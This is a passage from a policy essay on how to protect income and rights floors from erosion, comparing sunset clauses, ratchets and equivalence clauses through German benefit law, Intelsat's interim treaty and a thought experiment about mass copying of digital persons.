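| Sunset clause | The floor ends on a fixed date | Block its renewal |
| Scheduled review | The floor stays as it is | Hold the review and ignore the result |
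| Ratchet, which allows only improvements | The floor stays as it is | Let inflation cut its value, or leave some people out |
| Equivalence clause | The floor stays until someone offers a substitute that protects the same interest at least as well | Call a worse substitute equivalent |
| Interim agreement | The temporary terms continue | Delay the permanent terms |

A sunset clause forces people to reconsider a rule, which is useful for experiments. In 2009 Germany raised the benefit for children aged 6 to 13 to 70% of the adult rate, but only until the end of 2011. The Federal Constitutional Court took the expiry date as a sign that parliament did not think it had found a lasting solution.

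MacAskill has proposed that major new institutions for governing superintelligence should need reauthorisation after a fixed period. This makes sense for an institution with dangerous powers, because letting it expire protects people. But if an income floor had the same rule, its recipients would lose their protection unless they won a new vote each time it came up for renewal.

A scheduled review avoids that danger but can end up changing nothing. In November 2026, *Weniger Grundsicherungsgeld 2027?* (Piekarz 2026) reported that new calculations might lead to a cut in German benefits. Later that month, according to *Grundsicherung* (Klose 2026), the German parliament voted to freeze the rates until the middle of 2028, including the €563 a month for a single adult. The Bundestag's *Grüne fragen nach Deckelung der Regelbedarfe* (2026) reports that the Greens have asked the government about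 capping the rates and about a recalculation "without consequences". A freeze protects recipients from any cut the new calculation would bring, but also denies them any increase.

Germany also has a ratchet. The usual formula produced lower rates for 2026 than for 2025, so the 2025 rates stayed in force, according to the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025). But the ratchet protects only the amount in euros, not its purchasing power. The €563 rate dates from January 2024. If prices rise by 2% a year, that amount will have lost more than 8% of its purchasing power by mid-2028, even if the rule is followed.

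The 2010 judgment contains something close to an equivalence clause. The federal parliament could leave school costs out of a child's benefit only if the child had a legal claim under state law to have them covered. The government argued that education was the states' responsibility, but the court rejected this because it could find no such claims. A good equivalence clause would apply the same standard and count a substitute only if people had a legal claim to it.

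### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under a treaty that its members intended to replace. The treaty, published by HMSO as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by an international conference. The members aimed to have the permanent terms in force by January 1, 1970, and the interim terms would continue until the permanent ones took effect.

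The treaty also required the permanent arrangements that would replace it to keep the original aims, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, safeguard existing investments, and give all parties a chance to help determine general policy. An interim floor could similarly leave open the form of a future income guarantee, for example, but require that it cover everyone and that recipients be able to enforce it in court.

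MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American share started at about 61%. Major decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from others, so the United States could block any of them. The treaty also capped the combined share of later members at 17%, which kept the American share just above half.

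The permanent terms took effect on February 12, 1973, more than three years late. By then, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, membership had grown from 11 countries to more than 80, and a 1971 agreement had broadened control of the system. So the strongest member eventually accepted less power, though it kept its advantage in the meantime. But it still needed other countries to use the network and help pay for it. A party that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might leave the temporary terms in place forever.

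Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and recommends avoiding lock-in of major decisions where possible. For rights and welfare floors, the most useful part of the Intelsat model is probably the list of conditions for the successor agreement, because it reassures people about the permanent terms before anyone has written them.

### A ratchet meets mass copying

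Suppose a country of one million people produces $80 billion a year. It pays everyone $15,000 a year, or $15 billion in total, and its constitution forbids lowering the payment or narrowing eligibility. The population then doubles every month through copying, while output hardly changes. After three months, eight million people are entitled to $120 billion a year, one and a half times what the country produces.

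Parliament cannot reduce the payment or exclude the copies. It could ban further copying, but the ratchet would still protect the seven million copies that already exist. If an earlier parliament had raised the payment to $30,000 during a boom, the cost would have reached $120 billion a month sooner. A ratchet keeps a country's most generous promise in force even if the country could afford it only briefly.

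The government could technically comply by printing so much money that the $15,000 it paid everyone bought very little. This would hurt the humans first, because they cost far more to keep alive.

An equivalence clause would give parliament a better option. If a copy needs only $83 worth of electricity and hardware a year, parliament could guarantee those directly and keep paying humans $15,000. Supporting the seven million copies would then cost about $580 million instead of $105 billion. An income protects other interests besides staying alive, so a fair substitute would probably have to include communication and some spending money. Even at $1,000 per copy, the whole scheme would cost $22 billion, which the country could afford.

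This only delays the problem. Before the end of the tenth month, the copies, at $83 each, would need all the money the country had left after paying the humans. Under the equivalence clause, parliament could not give the copies less than they needed, so the country would still have to limit copying.

The clause could make a limit easier to introduce. Parliament could require anyone who makes a copy to put up a bond for its upkeep, and let the bond replace the public payment. If the bond was large enough and the copy had an enforceable claim to it, the bond could count as equivalent to the payment. A strict ratchet might forbid the change, because future copies would lose their claim on the state. Either way, parliament would have to act early, because a bond rule would not cover copies already made without one.

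A government that had waited too long might propose pausing most of the copies and storing them until it could afford to run them. Storage would preserve their existence but not their ability to take part in society, so it would not be equivalent to running them. The cost of running so many copies would still give the government a strong incentive to argue that it was.

### Who would have to approve a change

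One safeguard is to require the consent of the people whose floor would change. But if all claimants could vote, anyone able to make copies could make enough of them to win. The rules could limit the vote to people who existed before the proposal, though this would exclude the newest copies, who might be the first to lose their income.

The rules could instead require separate majorities of humans and digital persons. Like Intelsat's voting rule on major decisions, this would stop the larger group from acting alone, but it would also let either group block a reasonable change. In the example, $15,000 is about 180 times what a copy needs to survive, so the copies might well refuse to exchange it for electricity and a modest allowance.

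It therefore makes sense for the approval required to depend on what a change does. To replace a floor with an equivalent one, a government could need a vote in parliament and a ruling from an independent court that the substitute is at least as good. The government would have to prove this and publish its calculations, as the German parliament must. To reduce a floor, it would also need approval from a majority of the people who would lose by it. This arrangement relies heavily on the court, so it carries the dangers of giving interpreters power.

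If the government can still afford the old floor, it could test a new one more simply by offering both for a few years and letting each person choose. If most people freely moved to the new one, that would be better evidence in its favor than an expert report, and those who disliked it could go back. This would work for replacing cash with free housing, for example, but not for the copying crisis, in which the country can't afford the old floor.

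Emergencies are harder because all these procedures take time. A constitution could let a government suspend part of a floor for 30 days, with the suspension ending automatically unless a large majority voted to extend it. But 30 days could be most of a lifetime for a very fast mind. Any power to suspend a floor should therefore exclude whatever people need to survive, and should limit how much time those affected experience under the suspension.

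### When "obsolete" is an excuse

Suppose that in 2060 a government proposes to stop requiring unenhanced humans' consent to medical treatment because AI doctors almost never make mistakes. That might be true, and patients would struggle to dispute it. But consent also protects people's control over their own bodies, which matters even when the doctor is right, so the doctors' accuracy isn't enough to show that the requirement is obsolete.

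A proposal to drop a protection as out of date is most dangerous when the people it protects have become weak. A government that no longer needs their work or votes can save money by declaring the protection out of date, and may sincerely believe that it is.

Efforts to repeal a floor offer a partial check on whether it is still needed. A floor that no longer prevents anything people want to do is almost no burden to keep, which is one reason nobody campaigns to repeal the ban on quartering soldiers. If a government works hard to repeal a floor that supposedly no longer matters, it may be planning something the floor forbids.

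This check doesn't work for an obstructive floor, because honest and dishonest officials would both complain that it obstructs them. An equivalence clause helps tell them apart. An honest official can offer another way to protect the same interest, while a dishonest one has to argue that the interest no longer needs protecting or that a poor substitute is good enough.

A government can also exclude weak people from a protection without calling it obsolete. The German government holds that its ratchet does not cover the basic benefits of asylum seekers during their first 36 months in the country. Those benefits fell on January 1, 2025, according to the Bundesrat (2025), the chamber that represents the German states. EAH Jena, a university with a law clinic, notes that some courts have disagreed with the government and that the 2026 rates are still below the 2024 rates.

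Under an earlier law, asylum seekers' cash benefits did not rise from 1993 until the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on them in 2012, although the cost of living had gone up by at least 30%, as ESCR-Net's *Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court in the proceeding 1 BvL 10/10* reports. A fixed payment loses about 23% of its purchasing power when prices rise by 30%. The court found the benefits unconstitutional and ordered considerably higher payments until parliament passed a new law.

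Asylum seekers could not vote in German elections, and parliament had neglected them for nearly two decades. They won in court because the right to a minimum income covered every person in need and the judges were willing to enforce it against the government. The ruling worked because the government obeyed it, which a future government with little need for its citizens might not do.
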